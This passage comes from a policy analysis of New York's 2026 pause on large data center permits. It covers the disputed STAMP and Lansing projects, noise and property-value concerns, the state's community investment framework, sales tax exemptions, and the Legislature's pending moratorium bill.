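The larger version would create only three more permanent jobs. Together, the 125 jobs would pay about $11 million a year, at an average salary of $88,461.

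Opponents often cite the incentives per job, which is a fair way to judge the project as a jobs program. That figure overstates the cost to taxpayers if Stream would build only with the incentives, because without them there would be no project to tax. If Stream would build anyway, taxpayers lose the whole amount.

Paid evenly over 30 years, the $285 million would come to $9.5 million a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, those payments would be worth about $146 million at the start.

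GCEDC leads the environmental review and considers the incentives, and it could earn $76 million to $126 million in fees from Stream if its board approves the project. Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026) reports that state officials, local lawmakers and leaders of the Nation raised concerns about this. The fees give residents a good reason to want another agency in charge of the review, though they don't prove that GCEDC would judge the project unfairly.

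Members of the Nation fear that constant light and noise would harm the old-growth forest where they hunt and gather medicinal plants, and that runoff would pollute a creek, according to Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025). Payments to the town or county would not compensate the Nation for these harms unless an agreement included the Nation.

The project was still in dispute in December 2026. None of the order's exemptions covers an ordinary commercial data center, although the headline of Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* implies that the state exempted this one. The order puts on hold any discretionary DEC application from Stream that the agency had not found complete by July 14.

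The order does not seem to have ended Stream's plans. Just before it was issued, Plug Power, a hydrogen company, announced that it would sell its land at STAMP to Stream for $142 million. Plug's chief executive then said the sale would go ahead, with a final closing deadline in March, according to Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*. Opponents still wanted the project stopped permanently, and in November the Global Justice Ecology Project (2026), in *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land*, asked supporters to urge Hochul to do so.

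### Noise and property values

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and backup generators add to the noise during tests and outages. Dry cooling can save water and still be loud. The most useful measurement is the sound level at the nearest home on a quiet night, taken before the data center opens and again when it runs at full load in hot weather.

Residents near STAMP raised this problem in written questions to their town. One question in Town of Alabama's *Data Center Questions* (2026) describes a sound level as more than 10 decibels below the local daytime limit but 6 decibels above the nighttime limit. The two limits must therefore be more than 16 decibels apart, which is a big difference because an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. A data center has to meet both limits, so a developer that cites only the daytime one makes its project look quieter than it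 is.

Another resident objects that the limits use only A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale that "does not capture" low-frequency noise. The scale does include low-pitched sound, but gives it much less weight because people hear it less well. A 70-decibel hum at 63 hertz counts as only about 44 dBA. Low hums also pass through walls more easily than higher sounds, so a site could meet a dBA limit and still disturb people indoors. The C-weighted scale gives low frequencies more weight, and a town can set limits using both scales.

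Distance reduces noise less than residents might expect. The town planning board's draft findings from May 2026 describe a 400-foot buffer around the project site and "appropriate buffers" next to the Nation's land (Town of Alabama, 2026). Sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a fan that measures 60 decibels at 100 feet would measure about 48 at 400 feet. But a hundred such fans together would measure about 68 at 400 feet. In Lansing, TeraWulf proposes to put its cooling equipment at ground level, where walls and terrain can block more of the sound.

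Kassahun (2026) reports in *WNY weighs AI data center expansion* that people living near an operating data center in Western New York say they feel its downsides. Their complaints show that its noise bothers some neighbors, but not how loud it is or how many people it affects.

TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in Niagara County could be a good test of the company's promises in Lansing. Like the Lansing site, it is at a former coal plant on a lake, and it already runs computers for bitcoin mining and AI. But there seem to be no published before-and-after measurements of its noise or its effect on house prices. The state could ask for sound readings there without waiting for a new data center to open.

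Laurie Hemmings, who voted for the Lansing ban, cited concerns about neighboring property values. Researchers could test such concerns by comparing sale prices near a site with those of similar homes farther away, before and after the proposal. In Lansing, the comparison should be with homes near a closed power plant, because the site has one now. If buyers stay away while a project is in dispute, prices could fall before construction starts and recover once the town decides. A study that began on opening day would miss any such drop, and a study of the dispute alone would measure only the effect of uncertainty.

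### How towns bargain, and what they don't know

A town can refuse to rezone land or can attach conditions to its approval, which gives a developer a reason to negotiate. The two sides often put their terms in a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises payments, infrastructure, local hiring or limits on noise.

In *Community Benefits Agreement Suggestions from the committee members* (2026), committee members in the Town of Lysander, near Syracuse, suggested that a developer pay for all infrastructure upgrades, cover any increase in the cost of energy and water, and add more electricity to the system than it uses. A contract can easily cover a new sewer line, but energy costs are much harder because the town would have to show how much one data center had raised a statewide market price.

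Developers know things that a town board doesn't, such as who will use the data center, how much that customer will pay and which other sites are available. Suppose a site in one town is worth $400 million more to a developer than the next-best site. The town could ask for almost that much and the developer would still come. If the board believes the difference is only $40 million, it may settle for a tenth of what it could have had. Many developers also pay for the technical studies the board relies on, and some ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

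Towns also have few earlier deals to learn from. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes only eight signed agreements and calls the analysis the first of its kind.

### The Community Investment Framework

Hochul's order gave the state's economic development agency, Empire State Development, 60 days to write a guide for these negotiations. The deadline was September 12, and the agency released its Community Investment Framework on September 15, according to Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. Its formula is simple:

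recommended investment = at least $1 million × megawatts of utility demand.

A 50 MW data center would therefore invest $50 million in its host community. TeraWulf's would invest $300 million, or about $27,000 per resident of Lansing, and Stream's would invest $500 million. The money could pay for roads, water systems, schools, housing or child care, among other things.

The framework is voluntary, and the town and developer would still negotiate the amount and timing. It advises officials to involve residents before negotiating and to limit any confidentiality to trade secrets and similar material, according to *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026). It also recommends that data centers publicly report their jobs, water use, energy demand and payments every year. Morales (2026), in *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*,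 adds that towns should plan for maintenance costs and the possibility that a developer abandons its site.

Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) describes the recommended amounts as much higher than usual. They are still small compared with the cost of building a data center. Stream's project would cost about $22 million per megawatt, and the recommended investment would add less than 5 percent to that.

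Morales reports that the framework could bring New York towns more than $9 billion, but they would receive that much only if developers built more than 9,000 MW. For the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects by 2036, the total would be $1.7 billion.

Basing the formula on "utility demand" could reward the wrong projects. If the term is read literally, a 300 MW data center that generated 200 MW with its own gas turbines would have only 100 MW of utility demand and a target of $100 million, even though the turbines would make it worse for people living nearby. The target also doesn't depend on how close the data center is to homes. A town could account for on-site generation and distance from homes in its own negotiations.

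In *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the government watchdog group Reinvent Albany urged the state to favor community-wide improvements over "goodies to buy off individual residents". This would be fairer to neighbors, since a cash payment to every household in town would give someone living five miles from a data center as much as someone living next to its fans.

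The framework reduces uncertainty mainly by giving inexperienced boards an opening figure and a list of terms, but they still won't know whether a developer will accept. Joseph Wetmore, Lansing's deputy supervisor, doubted that any negotiated benefits could make up for lasting effects on residents' surroundings.

### Tax exemptions and jobs

Hochul also wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for massive data centers, according to WebWire. This could bring in more than the framework, although the July press release put no value on it. As a rough example, suppose that the taxable equipment in an AI data center costs $30 million per megawatt and the combined state and local sales tax is 8 percent, a common rate upstate. A 50 MW site would then pay

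50 MW × $30 million × 0.08 = $120 million,

more than twice the framework's $50 million. About half would go to the state. Operators replace their servers every few years, so they would pay much of the tax again. For 1,700 MW, the same assumptions give about $4 billion for the first set of equipment. That is an upper estimate, because some developers would probably choose a state that kept its exemptions.

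Reinvent Albany found that public agencies had provided at least $321 million in tax exemptions and power subsidies for 11 Rockland County data centers since 2013, according to *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026). The data centers created 298 full-time equivalent jobs, at a cost of $1.078 million per job. Stream's request is almost 11 times as much per job.

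Empire State Development acknowledges that data centers "are not major local job generators", Ward reports. The strongest local economic case for a data center is therefore its construction work and tax revenue, and exemptions reduce that revenue. Khalifeh reports that Hochul has committed to passing the repeal in the next legislative session, so until then towns and developers can't be sure how much tax a new project would pay.

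### What local moratoria have done

Several towns and cities have adopted their own pauses. The Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, unanimously approved a one-year moratorium on AI data centers on August 3, 2026 (WKBW, *Town of Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium on data centers*, 2026). A developer had proposed a $2 billion data center there and in June described the project as delayed but not on hold (Kassahun, *Developer*, 2026). Six days after signing her order, Hochul visited the town hall to discuss it with residents and officials (WKBW, *Hochul highlights data center moratorium*, 2026). The town adopted its own moratorium two weeks after her visit, so local officials evidently didn't want to rely on the state's pause alone.

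*North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns* (Kassahun, 2026) reports that nearby North Tonawanda extended its moratorium by a year in June to learn more about a plan to turn a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data center. A moratorium only postpones the decision unless officials use the time to write rules, and the extension suggests that the first period wasn't long enough.

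Local moratoria can cover projects that the order misses. Hughes and Chayes report that Laura Shindell, the New York State director of Food & Water Watch, pointed out that the order excludes smaller data centers that have also drawn opposition. Residents near a proposed 40 MW site can rely only on their local government and the ordinary permit process.

A moratorium can also lead to a lawsuit. Hill County, Texas, repealed its pause after a federal suit and adopted new approval procedures instead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). The case is a poor guide to how a New York court would rule, because Texas counties have much weaker land-use powers than New York towns. But a small town that can't afford the legal fees may give in to a lawsuit it could win.

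### The uncertainty that a pause creates

Developers can fairly say the state has made their projects less predictable. TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, told Lansing residents in October that the company had invested time and money under the existing rules and deserved a decision on the merits. The order has no fixed end date, so a developer can't tell a lender or customer when construction might start. Stream may have to complete its $142 million land purchase in March before it knows what standards the state will set.

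Todd Brewer, president of the Tompkins-Cortland Building Trades Council, argued that the moratorium Lansing considered in 2025 would hurt workers in the short term and damage the town's economic future, according to Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium*. Waiting a year for a permit is harder on construction workers who need the job than on a company with an 80-year lease.

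Local governments may also be counting on the revenue. If Stream's project were delayed by a year, Genesee County would wait another year for payments averaging $9.5 million annually, and if Stream gave up, the county would lose them all. Third Way's *No Free Ride* describes a similar situation in Jay, Maine, where a closed paper mill had provided a fifth of the tax base. The town secured a $550 million data center, and Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium partly to preserve the project.

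These costs are real, but before the order developers had no guarantee of approval and towns had no guarantee of revenue. Part of the disappointment comes from treating a proposal as a signed contract. The pause would be easier to defend if the state set an end date and told towns whether to continue their own reviews. In Lansing, uncertainty about whether to continue helped turn a review into a vote on a ban. Hemmings said the town should wait for state regulations before allowing development.

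### Evidence that uncertainty had fallen

Each of the residents' questions has a practical test.

| What residents want to know | What to measure | Sign of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Will it come, and how big will it be? | Changes in size after the developer applies; named users and signed power contracts | Smaller changes, and more projects with a known user |
| What will it do to the neighborhood? | Noise and water use after opening, compared with the forecast | Results close to what the developer predicted |
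| What will the town gain? | Payments and jobs delivered, compared with the agreement | Developers keep their promises or forfeit a deposit |
| Who decides, and when? | Time from application to final decision; rulings that a board or court later reverses | Shorter reviews and fewer reversals |

Stream's and TeraWulf's projects are the baseline for the first test. Stream's planned floor area grew by 144 percent between versions, and TeraWulf's shrank by 42 percent. If developers who apply under the new rules change their plans much less, residents will have a better idea of what they are asked to accept. The Legislature's moratorium bill could help. According to the New York State Senate, it would require an in-person hearing in a host community at least three months before DEC issues a permit.

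The fairest way to judge the state's rule changes is to compare projects of similar size that applied before and after them. Fewer disputes would not be enough to show that the changes worked, because disputes also end when developers leave. The first evidence could come from the applications that DEC takes up when the pause ends. Evidence on noise and payments will take years longer because the data centers have to be built first.

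## Does a permit pause address the three reasons?

The pause best addresses Hochul's concern about natural resources, because the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) regulates air pollution, wetlands and large water withdrawals. It does much less about utility bills, which depend on regulators and markets outside DEC's control. The pause can reduce uncertainty if the state uses the time to write clear rules, but the order doesn't require it to last until those rules take effect. The Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the Legislature passed in June, deals with electricity costs more directly. As of early December 2026, Hochul had not signed or vetoed it.

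### What the pause adds for each reason

The New York Public Service Commission (PSC) had been working on data centers' costs for five months when Hochul signed the order. In February it said it was exploring new connection rules that would "relieve these facilities' impact on rates" (PSC, 2026). The PSC didn't need a pause on environmental permits for that work. New Jersey also acted on rates without one. A week before Hochul's order, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three bills that, among other things, created a separate rate-setting process for data centers, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). Earthjustice (2026) welcomed Hochul's order but noted that special rates for data centers would have to come from the PSC.

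A pause can still hold prices down for a while by delaying new demand. NYISO expects about 1,700 MW of new data centers by 2036, or 170 MW a year if they open at an even pace. If all 1,700 MW would raise the wholesale price by $10.48 per MWh, as data centers did in PJM in early 2026, delaying a tenth of that demand would save about $1.05 per MWh, or 63 cents a month for a household using 600 kWh. The real saving would probably be smaller, because some projects don't need the paused permits and because delayed data centers would also start paying toward the grid's fixed costs later.

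The pause does more for water and wetlands. DEC could already refuse a harmful withdrawal, but by holding applications while it reviews its water rules, it avoids approving a badly placed site that stricter rules would have blocked.

| Harm | Who can prevent it | What the pause does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher market prices | NYISO, developers of new power plants | Delays some demand | Prices after the data centers open |
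| Grid costs shifted to other customers | The PSC and utilities | Nothing directly | Connection agreements signed on old terms |
| Strain on water supplies | DEC and town water systems | Holds many withdrawal and discharge permits | Water that a data center buys from a town |
| Local air pollution and lost wetlands | DEC and town boards | Holds many air and wetland permits | Projects that need only routine approvals |
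| Uncertainty for residents | The state, towns and developers | Gives the state time to write rules | When the pause ends and what follows it |

The pause could end before new rules are ready. If the Department of Public Service (DPS) finished its environmental review in July 2027, DEC would have just completed its recommendations on water withdrawals, and changing the regulations could easily take another year. DEC would then have to resume reviewing the applications under the old withdrawal rules, though it could use the findings to justify conditions on individual permits.

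### What the 50-megawatt threshold leaves out

The order's threshold excludes very little of the demand in NYISO's queue. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers in the queue, totaling 9,682 MW. They average 346 MW, nearly seven times the threshold. Their total is about three-quarters of the 12,670 MW that all large customers had requested by May, so the order's figure of nearly 12,000 MW for data centers is probably too high.

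But many smaller sites don't have to join the queue. The order wouldn't cover 40 MW data centers, and ten of them would use almost all of the grid's 417 MW margin for summer 2026. A single 40 MW center that cooled its servers by evaporation at the industry-average rate would need about 456,000 gallons of water a day, enough to strain a small town's water system.

The exception for routine approvals could matter more than the threshold, because it applies to projects of any size. In comments on the state's environmental review, 24 groups warned that even the largest data centers can avoid state permits, depending on where and how developers build them. They asked the state to evaluate a mandatory permit for every new or expanding data center, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). A 300 MW project on dry, cleared land now needs only registrations, but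 a mandatory permit would let DEC stop it or place conditions on it.

### What the Legislature's bill would do

DLA Piper describes the order as narrower than the bill, which is true of most provisions, but the order is stricter on expansions and could last longer. The bill's terms below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026).

| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
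|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the pause | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals on hold | Discretionary DEC approvals | All new DEC approvals, including registrations |
| Length | Until DPS submits its findings | One year after the bill takes effect |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if DEC had found the application complete | Exempt if construction has begun |
| Expansions | On hold | DEC may still modify existing permits |
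| Main exemptions | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care | Manufacturing, and research sites that public research institutions control |
| Rates | DPS considers a fund and the PSC may create new rates | The PSC must require a separate rate class |
| Agency leading the review | DPS | DEC |

The bill's exemption for projects under construction rewards developers who start early. Hochul's order already blocks many projects of 50 MW or more, but a developer planning a 30 MW site could try to break ground before she signs the bill. The bill doesn't define "commencing construction", so developers and the state could disagree over whether clearing the land is enough.

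Other parts of the bill apply to existing data centers. The new rate class would include existing sites of 20 MW or more. Every data center with a peak load of at least 5 MW would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, two-thirds starting in 2035 and 90 percent starting in 2040. Existing operators would have two years to meet new efficiency goals. The order's pause affects an existing data center only if its operator wants to expand it.

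The bill also tries to deal with market prices, which ordinary connection charges don't cover. It would require the PSC to estimate each year how much large data centers had raised the price of power, and to charge them for the increase. The charge could be very high. Suppose 1,700 MW of new data centers used 12 million MWh a year and raised the wholesale price by $5 per MWh. Other customers, who use about 150 million MWh, would pay up to $750 million more a year. Charging that to the data centers would cost them

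$750 million ÷ 12 million MWh = $62.50 per MWh,

on top of a wholesale price that averaged $74.40 in 2025. Some developers would bring new power supplies to avoid raising the price, and others would build elsewhere.

The PSC would have trouble setting that charge accurately. In PJM, analysts disagreed about how much of a price increase was due to data centers and how much to power plant closures. In New York, hundreds of millions of dollars a year could depend on the answer. Developers could also object that a chip factory using as much power would raise the price by the same amount but pay no such charge.

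The bill protects other customers from stranded costs less than it first appears to. A separate rate class needs collateral to protect them, and under the bill regulators "may" write rules requiring it but don't have to.

The bill would create a separate water rate class and make new large data centers pay to prevent water shortages and sewer strain in their host communities. This would apply even when a data center bought its water from a town, a case that DEC's withdrawal permits can miss. Developers would also have to pay for local infrastructure and for home equipment for residents, such as heat pumps and rooftop solar panels.

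The bill's pause could end before DEC finishes its report and the new rates take full effect. If Hochul signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the pause would end a year later, but the report wouldn't be due until the end of June 2028. DEC could therefore approve data centers for six months without the findings that were supposed to guide it. Utilities would have until June 1, 2030 to put the new rates fully into effect, although the PSC couldn't approve any other rate change for a utility in the meantime unless it included the new class.

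### Hochul's decision on the bill

Before the June vote, the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reported that Hochul might resist the bill. After she issued the order, Hodgson Russ thought she would probably veto the bill by the end of the year. Lawmakers kept pressing her. On July 27, French (2026) reported in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* that they still wanted a role. In August, a group of them toured potential data center sites to rally support, according to Hughes (2026) in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

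The day after the election, 388 of the 759 bills that had passed both houses still needed a decision, according to NYPIRG's *WITH ELECTION IN REAR VIEW MIRROR, GOVERNOR HOCHUL MUST DECIDE THE FATE* (2026). *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reported that Hochul had signed 40 more and vetoed 21 by November 23. There seems to have been no report by early December that she had signed or vetoed the data center bill. She has until the end of December to decide.

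Hochul could also sign the bill with a chapter amendment, meaning that lawmakers first agree to pass specific revisions the next year. Clark reports that she negotiated at least five chapter amendments in the November batch. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, said during the debate that she expected such amendments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. Once the Legislature formally delivers the bill, Hochul has 10 days to act.

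One of Hochul's November vetoes suggests where she might want changes. She rejected a bill that would have stopped utilities from charging customers for certain legal and workers' compensation costs, arguing that the companies couldn't fully control them. Data centers could make a similar argument about the price of power, which also depends on fuel costs and the weather.

The Legislature passed the data center bill with enough votes to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. Even the lower Senate count, 43–17 in TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*, is enough. But New York legislators rarely override a governor, and a veto in late December would leave them only days to override it before a newly elected Legislature takes over.

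### The dispute over the environmental review

The public originally had until October 20 to comment on the PSC's draft scope. On October 16, Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for a 120-day comment period and five public hearings, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). The state extended the deadline to November 4. A 120-day period would have lasted until mid-January.

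The data center bill's 120 days and regional hearings apply to the draft report, a later stage, although the legislators said their request better matched the bill. The public will get another chance to comment when the state publishes its own draft statement. Commenting early still matters because adding a subject is much easier before the studies begin. State rules allow people to raise an issue later if they explain why it is important and why they didn't raise it sooner, so the legislators slightly overstated the limit when they said in their press release that anything missing from the final scope can't be part of the review.

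The review covers more than how data centers connect to the grid, though critics say it centers on that. The draft also lists water, air, public health, farmland, noise, odor, lighting and community character, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs*, so the claim in readMedia's release on the October 28 rally that the review covers only grid connections is wrong.

A list of subjects doesn't guarantee a thorough study, however. The 24 groups have a better argument about what the state will compare. An environmental review compares a proposal with a "no action" case, and the groups say that in the draft's no-action case, data centers keep arriving without the proposed reforms. If 1,700 MW would arrive without the reforms and 1,500 MW with them, the state could use the upstate emission rate for added demand to report that the reforms save about 600,000 tons of carbon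 dioxide a year. Compared with no new data centers, the same 1,500 MW would add 4.8 million tons a year.

The PSC's approach is the usual one, because "no action" normally means what would happen if the agency did nothing. But Hochul paused permits so that the state could decide how to treat data centers, and a comparison with building no new data centers is also useful for that decision. The state could include both comparisons.

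The groups also want defined roles for DEC and the Department of Health, since the PSC has little expertise in water or toxic pollution. Thompson Hine reports that the order already directs DPS to work with DEC on the final statement, but the draft apparently doesn't define DEC's role.

The groups' press release says that New York City found "similar inadequacies", but the passage it quotes from the city's comments is milder. There, the city asked the PSC to clarify parts of the draft so that the review would adequately cover the range of possible development, cumulative effects, reliability, water and environmental justice, but didn't say that the review was too narrow to be useful.

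The PSC doesn't seem to have issued a final scope by early December. Finishing the review ends the pause, so both sides have reasons to care about the review's pace. Eric Weltman of Food & Water Watch complained at the time of the rally about "a shoddy analysis that would end the moratorium". A developer with an application on hold benefits if the state finishes quickly, unless the work is so poor that a court later rejects it.

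### Jobs, investment and slow reviews

Business groups and construction unions say the pause will send jobs to other states. Hughes and Chayes quote Stacey Sikes, who leads the Long Island Association, a business group, as saying that "investment and innovation will locate elsewhere". Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, whose members install cooling systems, accused Hochul of "taking her ball and going home" instead of writing safeguards.

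New York could lose construction work and tax revenue, because a developer that can't get a permit may build in Ohio or Texas. If the developer waits out the pause instead, New York gets the work later. Fewer permanent jobs are at risk. Stream's proposed 500 MW complex in Genesee County, for example, would employ 125 people. A project that moved to Pennsylvania could still raise New Yorkers' energy bills by reducing the electricity New York imports and raising the price of gas.

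Unlike the order, the Legislature's bill would require prevailing wages and apprenticeship or training programs for construction workers on new data centers of 5 MW or more. Projects with certain union agreements would be exempt from the wage rules. These terms might win over some union members, but only if developers still wanted to build.

Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives a figure that is too low as a total for everything the order might affect, since Stream's project alone would cost $11.2 billion. "Halting" is also too strong, because Stream still planned to buy its land after the order, and TeraWulf submitted a new design for Lansing in November. These cases don't show that the pause is harmless, because companies that have already spent money on a site are the least likely to leave. Researchers could learn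 more about the pause's effect by comparing withdrawals from NYISO's queue before and after July 14 with withdrawals from neighboring grids over the same months.

The state had also been trying to attract some of the same investment. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* cites up to $10 billion in tax credits for chip manufacturing and $90 million for AI research, and says such spending drew data center developers to New York. The order exempts chip factories and research, so Hochul can say she still supports the industries she subsidized. Commercial data centers that came to New York to be near those industries don't get the same protection.

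Republicans objected to the review itself as well as the pause. Assembly Minority Leader Ed Ra said he understood the need for a deliberate approach, but argued that New York's "hyper-regulatory process" causes delays and added costs. Assemblymember Charles Lavine, a Democrat, replied in effect that the issues were important enough to justify the time. A statewide review could eventually make approvals faster, because under state rules a project that meets the conditions set in a generic statement may not need a full statement of its own. Developers might then recover the year lost to the pause, but neighbors would have less chance to challenge the details of a particular site.

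### Whether the order could lose in court

No lawsuit against the order itself seems to have been reported by early December. A developer could argue that Hochul can't tell DEC to set applications aside, because the state's Uniform Procedures Act sets deadlines for handling them and an executive order normally can't override a statute. DEC generally has 15 days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete, and an applicant can sometimes force a decision if the agency misses a later deadline.

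That argument would be weaker for many of the largest projects. Their applications usually become complete only late in the environmental review, so the time limit for a decision may not have started running. The developer would also need an application that the order was holding up. Signing the Legislature's bill would give the state a firmer legal basis, because a new statute can change the deadlines in an older one.

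### The cryptocurrency and fracking pauses

New York has paused permits for a computing industry before. On November 22, 2022, Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that directly supply cryptocurrency mines. DEC also couldn't renew an existing permit if the renewal would let the plant use more power for mining. The moratorium covered only "proof-of-work" mining, the method Bitcoin uses, in which computers consume a lot of electricity competing to solve puzzles. Mines that bought electricity from the grid could keep growing.

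The law also exempted applications already filed, including Greenidge's application to renew the air permit for its Seneca Lake plant. That plant, the best known of its kind, therefore kept mining throughout the pause. DEC settled its legal dispute with the company in 2025. The moratorium may have discouraged others from reopening old power plants to mine, but falling cryptocurrency prices in 2022 also gave them a reason not to.

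DEC had to prepare a generic environmental impact statement on mining, as DPS must now do for data centers. DEC doesn't appear to have finished the review before the pause expired in November 2024. The law set no permanent limits on mining, so the state lost its temporary protection before it had the information to decide on lasting limits. The same could happen under the Legislature's data center bill, since its pause would end six months before its report is due.

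Hochul's order avoids that gap by keeping the pause in place until the review is complete, but a review can take years. Advocates at the October rally wanted the state to follow the example of its review of fracking, which breaks up underground rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas. In 2008 Governor David Paterson told DEC to study high-volume fracking before issuing permits for it. DEC finished in 2015, nearly seven years later and under a different governor, and banned the practice. Fracking's opponents got a thorough review and the result they wanted, while companies and landowners who had signed gas leases waited those years for a decision.
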